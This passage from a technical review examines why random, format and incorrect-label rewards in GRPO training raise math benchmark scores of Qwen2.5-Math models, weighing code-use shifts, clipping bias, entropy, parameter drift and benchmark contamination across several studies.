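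In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues trained the models with a reward of 1 for any answer that contained the word "python" and 0 otherwise. Within 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in more than 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening, and the other models improved little.

This reward provides little training signal once nearly all rollouts contain the word. When 99% do, about 85% of groups of 16 contain it in every rollout and so contribute nothing to training. The model had little time to learn anything besides the change of style. But almost any reward raises this model's score, so a gain from the Python reward is weaker evidence than it would be in a model that responds only to correct rewards.

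The third experiment took code away. A rollout now earned its reward only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". If the extra code had produced the gains, they should have disappeared. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, over about 60 steps, were mixed:

- With the format reward, the score stopped improving.
- With the incorrect-label reward, the MATH-500 score rose as much as it had without the ban. Gains on AMC and AIME were smaller but did not disappear.
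- With the ground-truth reward, the score still rose.

The format result bears on how much of RLVR's effect is just better presentation. With code banned, the model could still learn to put its answers in a box, but that alone did not raise its score. The ordinary format reward may have worked mainly by making the model write code more often. Alternatively, better formatting may have helped, but the ban on code may have canceled the benefit by pushing the model into its weaker style.

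The incorrect-label result is a problem for the code explanation. In the ordinary incorrect-label run, 59% of the gain came from questions that moved from prose to code. When that switch was blocked, the model still reached the same MATH-500 score. Much of the apparent benefit of code must therefore have been available in prose as well. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also encouraged other useful habits, such as repeating less.

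The ban often helped the models that code badly. OLMo2-7B-SFT had gotten worse with the plain format and incorrect-label rewards, but with the ban added it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. This supports the broader idea that a reward with no information about correctness can raise a score by moving a model away from a bad habit.

Shao and colleagues did not report results for a ban on code combined with random rewards, the case that most needs explaining. Such an experiment would be hard to interpret, because a reward given by coin toss, but only to answers without code, consistently favors prose and so is no longer random.

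### How many points the shift can explain

A short calculation gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its original accuracy in each style, 60.9% with code and 28.0% in prose, and that training changed only how often it used code. Going from 65% to 95.6% code would then add

$$(0.956-0.650)\times(60.9-28.0)=0.306\times 32.9\approx 10.1\ \text{points}$$

Random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, and the shift in style predicts a little under half of that gain. Using the table's 35.0% for prose would lower the prediction to 7.9 points.

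If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, the model could have scored at most 60.9%, by using code for every question. The random-reward run ended at 70.8% and the ground-truth run at 78.5%, so in both runs the model must also have become more accurate in at least one of the styles.

The figure of 10 points is unreliable because it treats code as equally useful on all questions, and the model had not chosen its style at random. When Shao and colleagues forced it to use Python, it solved 322 of the 500 problems. If it still got 60.9% of its usual code questions right, it must have solved about 71% of the questions it would normally have answered in prose. Those questions seem to have been easier to solve with code, so switching them to code raised the score by more than the calculation implies.

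Other errors have the opposite effect. The calculation pairs the highest level of code use with the final score, and these may come from different points in training. Both figures are available at step 150, when code use was at 82.0% and the score had risen by 15.6 points. The shift to code then predicts a gain of only 5.6 points, or 36% of the actual gain. If the forced opening is the better guide, code accounts for 15.0 of the 21.4 points, or 70%, but part of that may be a general effect of changing the prompt. Code probably matters a good deal for this model under random rewards, but the evidence supports only a rough estimate of its share, between a third and two thirds.

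### Less repetition, and gains without more code

Shao and colleagues call code reasoning a case study and don't claim that it explains everything. They also examined repetition. The Qwen2.5-Math models often get stuck repeating themselves, which may keep them from reaching a final answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang and colleagues found repetition at the end of about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers to MATH-500, about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, and about 2% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's.

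To test whether this mattered, Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to any answer that contained some string more than ten times and 1 to every other answer. Scores on MATH-500 and AMC rose for both Qwen2.5-Math models. The other models improved very little or got worse, as one would expect if they seldom repeated themselves.

Ending the repetition could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by up to about 12 points. If none of the 20% of answers that were repetitive were correct, the model got about 62% of the others right. The estimate assumes it would be equally accurate on the repaired answers. The actual gain could be smaller, because some answers may have started repeating only after giving a correct result.

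One can't simply add these 12 points to the 10 from code. Shao and colleagues observed that answers with code often avoid the repetition problem, so code may help partly because a program and its output lead the model to a conclusion. Prose answers would then narrow the gap once they stopped repeating themselves. That would explain the large improvement on questions that stayed in prose. It would also explain why incorrect labels worked under the ban, since a rollout has to reach a readable answer to match a label. Nobody has published a breakdown that separates the two habits, so this remains a guess.

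The code explanation fits the results from ground-truth rewards least well. Code use rose sharply at first, then fell to 47.4% by step 150, below where it had started. On the fixed-accuracy calculation, this net drop should have lowered the model's score by 5.8 points, but the score rose by 28.8. Shao and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the model was gaining real knowledge from correct rewards and needed code less. The decline also follows from how GRPO works, because correct rewards favor prose once prose answers are right more often than code answers.

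Javaheri and colleagues found instead that rewarding correct answers reinforced the code habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, under two different software frameworks. They also trained the model to imitate code-free solutions from a larger Qwen model. Imitation removed the habit and gave a MATH-500 score of 83.6%, compared with 77.6% for reinforcement learning. Of the eight models they compared, this was the only one for which imitation did better on average across three math tests. They attribute this to the code habit, though the larger model's solutions may also have taught it other things. If they are right, the habit that raises this model's scores under random rewards also limits its gains under correct ones.

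Results for Qwen2.5-7B, which does better without code, show more clearly where the explanation works and where it breaks down. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues measured its code use on MATH-500 before and after training with four rewards. It began at 89.1%. The last column below applies the fixed-accuracy calculation, with Shao and colleagues' accuracies for this model:

| Reward | Code use after training | Actual gain in points | Gain predicted from code use |
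|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 12.4% | 30.2 | 16.6 |
| Incorrect label | 28.1% | 16.2 | 13.2 |
| Random | 94.2% | 16.7 | −1.1 |
| Format | 96.7% | 14.5 | −1.6 |

For incorrect labels, the shift from code to prose predicts most of the gain. Random and format rewards made code slightly more common, which predicts a small loss, but the score rose by about 15 points. Something other than the choice between code and prose must have improved. The prediction relies on only 39 prose answers from Qwen2.5-7B, but no plausible error in it would explain a gain of this size.

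Wu and colleagues also found a gain on a task where the model used no code before or after training. Random rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 60.4% to 69.2% on the Operation section of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles. Mao and colleagues, who obtained random-reward gains in OLMo models, attribute them to the starting model and the information in the prompt, not to code. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of research on faulty reward checks, still treated the matter as open in October 2026, with the code habit, contamination and the strength of the starting model as the competing explanations.

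## The dispute over how meaningless rewards can move a model in a useful direction

Random rewards favor neither code nor prose, yet after training on them Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 90% of its answers, and its score rose by 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues think GRPO's clip rule gave the training a direction by reinforcing whatever the model already did most. Other researchers have found that the clip affects very few tokens and that scores can rise without it. It is also possible that the updates had no direction, and that many haphazard changes to this particular model happen to raise its score.

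In June 2025, Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work. By February 2026, they were presenting clipping as the explanation in their revised abstract, although a detailed rebuttal had appeared in between.

### How clipping can turn random rewards into a push

With random rewards, the advantage is unrelated to the text, so upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel on average and teach the model nothing. Clipping can upset this balance, because once a token's probability has moved past a limit, GRPO ignores advantages of one sign but still acts on those of the other.

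Let μ be the average upward push, meaning the chance of a positive advantage multiplied by the average size of a positive advantage. Random advantages average zero, so the average downward push is also μ. For groups of 16 fair coin tosses, μ is about 0.48. As before, ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time, and ε is the clip range, here 0.2. There are three cases:

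- If ρ is below 1 − ε, a negative advantage has no effect, because the token has already fallen past the limit. A positive advantage still pushes it up. The average push is +μ.
- If ρ is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, advantages of both signs count and cancel out. The average push is zero.
- If ρ is above 1 + ε, a positive advantage has no effect and a negative one still pushes the token down. The average push is −μ.

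Averaged over the coin tosses, the token's contribution to the gradient is therefore

$$
\begin{cases}
+\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon\\
0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\
-\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon
\end{cases}
$$

One line in the first version of the paper misprints the condition under which a negative advantage takes effect as ρ < 1 − ε instead of ρ > 1 − ε. The paper's final formula is correct.

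The averaging also assumes that a rollout's own reward has not already influenced the ratios of its tokens. This is reasonable for these experiments because each rollout contributes to only one of the eight updates per batch, so only other rollouts' rewards can have changed those ratios before that update.

So far, the bias only pulls tokens back toward their probabilities at sampling time. To explain why it would favor likely tokens, Shao and colleagues point out that the limits are proportional to the starting probability:

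| Probability at sampling | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

No probability can exceed 1, so the likely token never reaches its upper limit and never receives the downward push. The same is true of any token that starts above 0.833. The unlikely token receives the push as soon as its probability rises by 0.004. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping keeps unlikely tokens from gaining much, so probability concentrates on the tokens the model already favored. Their reasoning follows DAPO, which made a similar observation about training on correct rewards.

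This example covers one token at a time, but the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Suppose there are only two options, with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15. If the likely one rises to 0.89, the other falls to 0.11, which is below its lower limit of 0.12. The bias then pushes the unlikely token back up. The clip therefore resists movement toward the likely token as well as away from it.

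A smaller preference for the likely token remains because the two limits are not equally far away. A network computes probabilities from scores on a logarithmic scale, where a 20% rise is a shorter distance than a 20% fall. For a token at 0.02, the lower limit is about 22% farther away than the upper one, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability). Random changes will therefore take such a token past its upper limit more often than its lower one, and the clip will push it down more often than up. The difference shrinks as the options become more even. If a single token decided between code at 65% and prose at 35%, the lower limit for prose would be only about 10% farther away than the upper one, so the clip would favor code only weakly.

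Shao and colleagues expect the same bias in every model, but they expect it to raise the score only when the model's dominant habit is a good one, as writing code is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are hard to reconcile with this view. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu and colleagues found that random rewards made the model write its error-prone code slightly more often, yet its score rose.

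### Training with the clip removed

Shao and colleagues tested their account by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards without clipping. In some runs they switched clipping off in the software. In the others they made only one update per batch, so that clipping had no effect. They did this either by raising the number of rollouts per update from 128 to 1,024 or by cutting each batch from 64 questions to 8.

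With clipping on, the model's score, its use of code, and the average probability it gave to the tokens it sampled all rose. That average probability stayed about constant with clipping off. None of the versions without clipping reproduced the rise in score and code use over 650 training steps.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the comparison with several random seeds, over 200 steps. The runs with clipping improved consistently, while those without it did not improve meaningfully on average. Among the runs without clipping, those with altered batch sizes stayed within a fairly narrow range, but those with the clip switched off in the software varied enormously, and some reached high scores.

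The steadier runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because they made only 200 updates in 200 steps, while an ordinary run makes 1,600. If random rewards merely push a model in random directions, an eighth as many updates will typically move it only about a third as far (1/√8, or 0.35). We would therefore expect flat curves from these runs whether or not the clip matters. Switching the clip off in the software is a fairer comparison because it keeps the number of updates the same, but it gave the most erratic results. Shao and colleagues suggest that noisy updates, combined with the instability of unclipped training, sometimes reinforce a useful pattern by accident.

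### Algorithms that stay flat, and a bandit with nothing to learn

Oertell and colleagues used random rewards to test the training algorithms themselves, because such rewards should leave the score roughly unchanged if the algorithm follows the true gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with PPO and GRPO, and with two algorithms that have no clip, RLOO and REBEL.

RLOO compares each reward with the average of the other rewards for the same question:

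$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)$$

Apart from the constant G/(G − 1), this is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation. REBEL compares pairs of answers to the same question. It adjusts the model so that the change in one answer's log-probability minus the change in the other's matches the difference between their rewards. With random rewards, that difference is zero on average, so the best fit leaves the model unchanged.

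The training algorithms RLOO and REBEL raised the math score with ground-truth rewards but left it nearly unchanged with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed the score considerably even with random rewards, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to shortcuts in PPO and GRPO, such as clipping and normalization, that can make their updates depart from the true gradient.

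GRPO's normalization cannot push the model in a particular direction, because random advantages still average zero after they are divided by the standard deviation. But when the rewards are fair coin tosses, the standard deviation is close to 0.5, so dividing by it roughly doubles every advantage. A model trained with GRPO could therefore drift farther than one trained with RLOO without being biased toward anything. Scores that rise on one seed and fall on another also look more like random drift than a steady push toward a good habit, though two seeds are very few.

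Oertell and colleagues found clearer evidence of bias in a two-armed bandit, a problem that involves no language model. The learner repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms, each of which gives a random reward. They gave both arms the same average reward, so there was nothing to learn. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did not shift the policy toward either arm, but GRPO shifted it toward whichever arm the starting policy already favored. Shao and colleagues predict a shift in this direction, and neither leaked test questions nor a habit of writing code can explain it. The experiment does not show how strong the bias is in a language model, where billions of shared parameters affect every choice.

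A different simulation, in Gao (2026), *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, found that random rewards had almost no effect. Gao simulated GRPO on problems described by a single number, the chance that the model's favorite answer is correct. Across five values from 0.20 to 0.80, random rewards never changed accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points. Gao treats this as a check that the simulator works. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points with random rewards, so the simulator must lack whatever caused that gain. The simulated model has no habits shared across problems, such as writing code, that an accidental change could strengthen on many questions at once.

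### Is the clip active often enough to matter?

Chen, Li and colleagues make the most detailed case against the clipping account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, a December 2025 paper that later appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with nearly the same settings as Shao and colleagues and recorded how often clipping took effect. It affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%, which is low even for GRPO training, where the share is usually below 1%.

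Chen and colleagues also trained the model several times each with and without clipping. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, nearly the reverse of what Shao and colleagues reported. Chen and colleagues then ran six trials at each of two tighter clip ranges, 0.15 and 0.1. Some of these runs failed to improve. The rest ended near 70% regardless of the range, and the tighter ranges mostly made the successful runs more alike. A tighter clip acts on more tokens, so if clipping caused the gain, the range should affect its size.

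It is unclear why the two groups got opposite results. Chen and colleagues say that the earlier study's prompt left out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues list it as part of their prompt. The results of Oertell and colleagues are even harder to compare with either group's because, as Chen and colleagues note, Oertell and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, used a learning rate one fifth as high and halved the batch size.

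Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that clipping bias gives the model no meaningful learning signal. For each rollout, they compare the unclipped objective, which is the sum of ρA over all its tokens, with the correction that the upper clipping limit makes to that sum. With realistic values, including rollouts of 4,096 tokens, clipping active on 0.1% of those tokens, and the learning rate of the experiments, the unclipped sum is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction, ignoring signs.

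The bound does not support that conclusion, because it concerns size, and Shao and colleagues' claim is about average direction. The unclipped sum may be large in any one update, but under random rewards its sign is also random, so it mostly cancels over many updates, while a small bias that always points the same way adds up. For example, a gambler who wins or loses $17 on each fair coin toss and pays a $1 fee per toss will typically have gained or lost about $170 through luck after 100 tosses, and paid $100 in fees. After 1,000 tosses, the amounts are about $540 and $1,000. They are equal at 17², or 289, tosses. Similarly, if the bias in each update were one seventeenth the size of the random part, the accumulated bias would equal the accumulated random part after about 290 updates, or 36 steps of a 300-step run.

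The bias may be much smaller than that, because the bound is only a maximum for the correction and the corrections for different tokens may partly cancel. But a ratio of 17 is compatible with a bias that dominates by the end of training.

Another weakness is that the bound applies to the value of the objective, while training follows its gradient. For a token with a positive advantage A and a ratio of 1.25, clipping reduces the token's contribution to the objective from 1.25A to 1.2A, a 4% change, but reduces its contribution to the gradient to zero. Clipping can therefore change the objective only slightly while having a much larger effect on what the model learns.

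Clipping's low activation rate is not decisive either. In an answer of 4,096 tokens, 0.1% is about four tokens, and changing just one may be enough to start a program instead of a sentence. The training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping account, because scores rose without the clip and did not depend on how tight it was.

### Confidence without accuracy

What clipping does change, according to Chen and colleagues, is policy entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's choices are. For a question x with possible answers y, it is

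$$\mathcal{H}(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

Low entropy means the model gives nearly the same answer every time. When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the entropy is 0.69. At 85 to 15 the entropy is 0.42, and at 99 to 1 it is 0.06.

An earlier formula from Cui and colleagues predicts changes in entropy from the correlation between an answer's log-probability and its advantage. If likely answers earn more reward than unlikely ones, the model becomes more certain. Random rewards don't correlate with log-probability, so the formula predicts no change. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

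Their explanation for the rise relies on a smaller effect that the earlier formula leaves out. Without clipping, the expected change in entropy after one update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{new}})-\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{old}})\big]\approx-\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi(\pi_{\text{old}})\,\eta^2$$

Here η is the step size, G is the number of rollouts per question, and Φ depends on how lopsided the model's choices already are. For two options with probabilities β and 1 − β,

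$$\Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

When two options are equally likely, Φ is 1 and entropy falls on average, because any random change makes the split less even. When the split is 85 to 15, Φ is about −0.21 and entropy rises on average. Φ changes sign when the more likely option has a probability of about 0.824. Entropy rises above that point roughly because a nearly settled choice has much more room to become less settled than more.

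Chen and colleagues estimated Φ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training questions, sampling 64 answers to each. Φ was negative for 358 of the questions, which fits the rising entropy in the unclipped runs. Clipping adds a term to their formula, and they calculate that under realistic settings entropy then falls overall.

This result agrees with part of the account they reject, since Shao and colleagues had also found that the model gave its sampled tokens higher probabilities when clipping was on. Both groups think that clipping makes the model more certain under random rewards, but they disagree about whether the extra certainty raised its scores.

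Chen and colleagues' runs show that certainty and accuracy do not always rise together. On the DeepScaleR questions, accuracy improved in some runs while entropy fell and in others while it rose. They then trained the same model on harder problems from past AIME exams. With the clip on, accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data but improved little, and in one run the model became more certain as its accuracy got worse. Without the clip, some runs improved and others declined, and entropy rose in one of the improving runs. Chen and colleagues think the outcome depends more on how well the model can already solve the training problems.

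Gao's simulation helps explain why certainty can help or hurt. Besides random rewards, Gao tried rewarding the most common answer in each group, which makes the model more likely to give the answer it already favored, whether or not that answer is correct. When the favored answer was correct on 65% of problems, final accuracy was 17.1 points higher than with random rewards. When it was correct on only 20%, final accuracy was 7.6 points lower.

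Chen and colleagues therefore advise caution with training methods that deliberately reduce entropy. Several groups, including EMPO's, had reported gains from rewarding a model's confidence without checking its answers. Such a method can work well when the model's most frequent answers are mostly right, but on harder problems it may reinforce mistakes, and the falling entropy won't show that this is happening.

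Chen and colleagues also show why developers use clipping. They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model already trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions, using random rewards without clipping. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients grew out of control and the score collapsed.

### Undirected drift

If clipping did not give the updates a direction, they may have had none. A random reward gives the parameters no average direction of change, but the average test score can still change. For example, a model that scores 50% might score 60% if a certain parameter were either a little higher or a little lower. Random steps up and down would cancel out on average, but each would raise the score by 10 points. Oertell and colleagues' expectation of a flat average curve holds only if random changes help about as much as they hurt.

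Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often random changes help. They took instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, added random noise to the parameters and tested the altered models without any further training. They define "solution density" as the chance that such a change improves the score by at least some margin m:

$$\delta(m)=\Pr\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

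Here s is the test score, θ stands for the original parameters, and ε is noise drawn separately for each parameter from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which they set to 0.005. (This ε has nothing to do with the clip range.) For each model they tested 500 random changes and counted how many at least matched the original score, which is the case m = 0:

| Test | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
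|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown | 8% | 60% |

Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For the largest model, most random changes did not lower accuracy on either test. Gan and Isola found that small models tend to sit at local peaks of accuracy, where nearly any change lowers it, while large models tend to sit in valleys, where nearby changes can raise it.

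In their discussion of related work, Gan and Isola briefly suggest that this density may partly explain why spurious rewards sometimes work, because a wrong direction might by chance be right enough. They did not train any model on random rewards to test the idea.

Their measurements also differ from the case at issue. Matching the original score is much easier than beating it by 21 points. The models were general-purpose and instruction-tuned, and the effect was weakest among the smallest ones, whereas random rewards improved even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Random-reward training changes parameters differently from added noise, because each update makes some of the model's own answers more or less likely.

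The changes also differ in size. Adam, a common update rule, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per update, so 2,400 updates at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ could shift a parameter by about 0.0012 at most, and by far less if the updates kept changing direction. Gan and Isola's noise typically moved each parameter by several times that maximum. Their results make drift a plausible explanation, but they do not show that the parameter changes reached by random-reward training are as likely to improve scores.

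A random change can also raise a model's score without making it better at math. Gan and Isola generated 3,000 random variants of a model, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, 19.0 points of the score came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had gotten wrong. They also found that the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others.

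Drift explains the run in which each rollout had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward better than clipping does. With rewards that rare, the average push μ fell from 0.48 to about 0.004, a factor of about 125. The random part of the updates shrank only by a factor of about eight, because the few groups that contained a reward still had large advantages. The clipping bias was therefore about 16 times weaker relative to the noise than in the ordinary run, yet the score still rose by at least 15 points.

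Drift doesn't easily explain other results. Shao and colleagues found consistent gains across seeds with clipping on and no average gain with it off. If the model sits in a valley, both sets of runs should have improved on average, at least when they had the same number of updates. Drift also doesn't specifically explain why code use rose with the score when clipping was on. Either result could be due to luck if there were few enough seeds.

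### A comparison that could decide the matter

More runs with the clip on would not settle the question by themselves, since both a clipping bias and a valley predict an average gain. The explanations differ in what they predict when the clip is off:

| Explanation | Average gain with the clip | Average gain without the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping favors a useful habit | Clearly positive | Near zero |
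| Drift, and most changes help | Positive | About the same |
| Drift, and changes help and hurt equally | Near zero | Near zero |

A useful experiment would train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards many times, with clipping in half the runs and without it in the other half. The prompt, training questions, learning rate and number of updates would have to be the same in both halves. The researchers would also need to choose the final step in advance, because scores fluctuate during these runs and choosing it afterward could make a temporary peak look like a gain. They would have to include runs that collapse in the average.

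The experiment needs enough seeds to distinguish an effect of clipping from chance. Suppose final scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is plausible when some runs stay near 50% and others reach 70%. With six runs in each half, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 10 × √(2/6), or 5.8 points, so even a ten-point advantage for clipping, about half the original gain, could easily be chance. With 16 runs in each half, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, and a ten-point difference would be hard to dismiss. At about a day per run, those 32 runs would take one machine with eight A100 processors about a month.

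Another test would be to record how often the model uses code in every run. If clipping amplifies the model's dominant habit, code should become more common in nearly all the runs with clipping, including any where the score does not rise. If the drift is undirected, the score should rise in some runs where code becomes rarer.

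## The view that the models had already seen the test questions

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, but they might help a model recall answers it has already memorized. The MATH problems have been on the web with worked solutions since 2021. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data included the MATH-500 questions, its gain of 21.4 points might come from recalling more answers rather than from improved mathematical ability.

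Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the main case for this view in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a month after the *Spurious Rewards* paper came out, and published the work at AAAI, an artificial-intelligence conference, in March 2026. (A different group, whose first author is also named Wu, wrote *Mirage or Method?*) They considered whether the test questions had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data or Qwen was so strong at mathematics that even meaningless rewards could help it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if strength were the cause, random rewards should also work on problems the model could not have seen.

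### Finishing a question from its first part

Wu and colleagues could not search Qwen's unpublished training data, so they looked for signs in the model's behavior that it had seen the questions. They gave the model the first 60% of each question and let it continue, always taking the most likely next token. They counted how often the model reproduced the missing text exactly, and how often its continuation contained the right answer to the original question.

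One MATH-500 question asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the question, which ends before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B completed the same opening as a different question, about divisors.

With 60% of each question, the results were as follows:

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes | Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers | Llama-3.1-8B completes | Llama-3.1-8B answers |
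|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

MinervaMath is a set of university-level science problems. This version of LiveMathBench came out after the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many questions from the older competition tests but none from the two newest ones.

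The endings of some questions are easy to guess. Given 80% of each question in MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.8% of them. Guessing is much harder with less text. Given only 40%, Llama completed 0.6%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2%, which is hard to explain unless Qwen had already seen the questions.

The evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B also memorized the answers is weaker, because a model can recall a question and then solve it. In the same setting, it solved 72.2% of the questions when given the full text. When given only part of the text, it completed 54.6% of the questions exactly and answered 53.6% correctly. If it solved 72.2% of the questions it completed exactly, those would account for about 39 of the 53.6 percentage points. The other 14 could come from questions it completed in slightly different words, or from better accuracy on questions it remembered.

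The AIME 2024 results are a clearer sign of memorized answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got four of the 30 questions right when given the full text, and also got four right when given only 80%, 60% or 40% of it. On AIME 2025 it got five right with the full text, one with 80% and none with less.

The leak affected more than one generation of models. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, the Qwen3 base models completed the rest for 21.8% of the questions at 4 billion parameters, 32.0% at 8 billion and 43.6% at 14 billion.

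These results suggest that leaked questions could explain why spurious rewards raised scores by about ten points on AIME 2024 but by at most 4.5 points on AIME 2025. Ten points is about three questions, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete six questions from AIME 2024, so leakage could account for the whole difference. AIME 2025 may also be harder for this model. Before training with these rewards, it averaged 18.3% on AIME 2024 and 6.9% on AIME 2025 over 16 attempts, although leakage could have caused that difference too. With only 30 questions a year, the scores are consistent with leakage but don't establish it.

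### Arithmetic that no one had published

To find out what random rewards do without leakage, Wu and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with i operations, the program takes one expression with j operations and another with i − 1 − j, then joins them with a randomly chosen plus, minus, times or division sign. Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 problems at each length from one to 20 operations. One of the five-step problems is

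$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\Big(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\Big)+81^2=8586.00036544592$$

A model will rarely get every decimal place right, so a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise would almost always be 0. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead:

$$r=1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\Big)$$

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first penalty depends on the size of the error and the second on its size relative to the answer. For the problem above, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, 8586.5 earns 0.75, and 8600 earns 0.50. A rough estimate of a large number therefore gets about half credit.

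Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, with 700 problems for training and 300 for testing. Correct rewards raised its score steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small, unsteady gains on five-step problems that mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. The researchers attribute those small gains to the model learning the answer format. Inverted rewards made its score collapse. Unlike the incorrect labels that helped on MATH-500, inverted rewards give credit for any nonsensical answer.

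Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem from each model before training and kept the best score. They call this measure Max@16 and treat it as the base model's performance boundary. Correct rewards also raised Qwen's ordinary score above its Max@16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never passed its own Max@16, even with correct rewards, and spurious rewards pushed it below its starting accuracy.

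Sixteen attempts are fairly few for testing what a model can solve, though. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and a 92% chance in 256. Scoring above the untrained model's Max@16 shows a large gain in reliability, but the untrained model might have found the same solutions with more attempts.

### Is arithmetic a fair substitute for competition problems?

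Wu and colleagues conclude from these runs that leakage, not Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. This does not follow, because the arithmetic problems differ from competition problems in important ways besides being new.

A competition problem usually allows several approaches, and Shao and colleagues think random rewards changed which one the model took. A long arithmetic expression allows only one sensible approach, working through the operations in order, so random rewards would improve little by changing the model's approach. Writing code might even hurt, because after writing a one-line program for the whole expression, the model would have to predict the final result in a single step. Random rewards should therefore fail on RandomCalculation under the code explanation as well as the leakage explanation, so the experiment can't separate the two.

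Wu and colleagues changed the training questions as well as the test. In the original experiments, the model trained on a broad collection of competition problems and took a different test. In the new experiments, it trained on 700 problems of a single type and took a test of the same type.

The arithmetic runs are strong evidence for a narrower conclusion, that random rewards do not improve mathematical ability in general. Correct rewards improved the model's calculation, which shows that the setup could detect learning, but random rewards did not reliably improve it.

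New competition problems are a better substitute. Yan, Li and colleagues, whose study of memorization appeared at ICML 2026, tested a Qwen model trained with spurious rewards on LiveMathBench and found only a marginal gain. Mostly the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so they attribute the gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. Spurious rewards therefore seem to help somewhat even without leaked questions, but far less than they do on MATH-500.

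### How training might bring a memory out

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only about half of the test questions before training, even though it may have memorized them. Part of the reason may be the chat template, the fixed text that marks a question as a user's message. When Wu and colleagues added Qwen's template, the share of MATH-500 questions that the model answered from 60% of the text fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. The model seems to have memorized the questions as plain web text, and the template made them harder to recall. Training on questions in the template might restore that recall.

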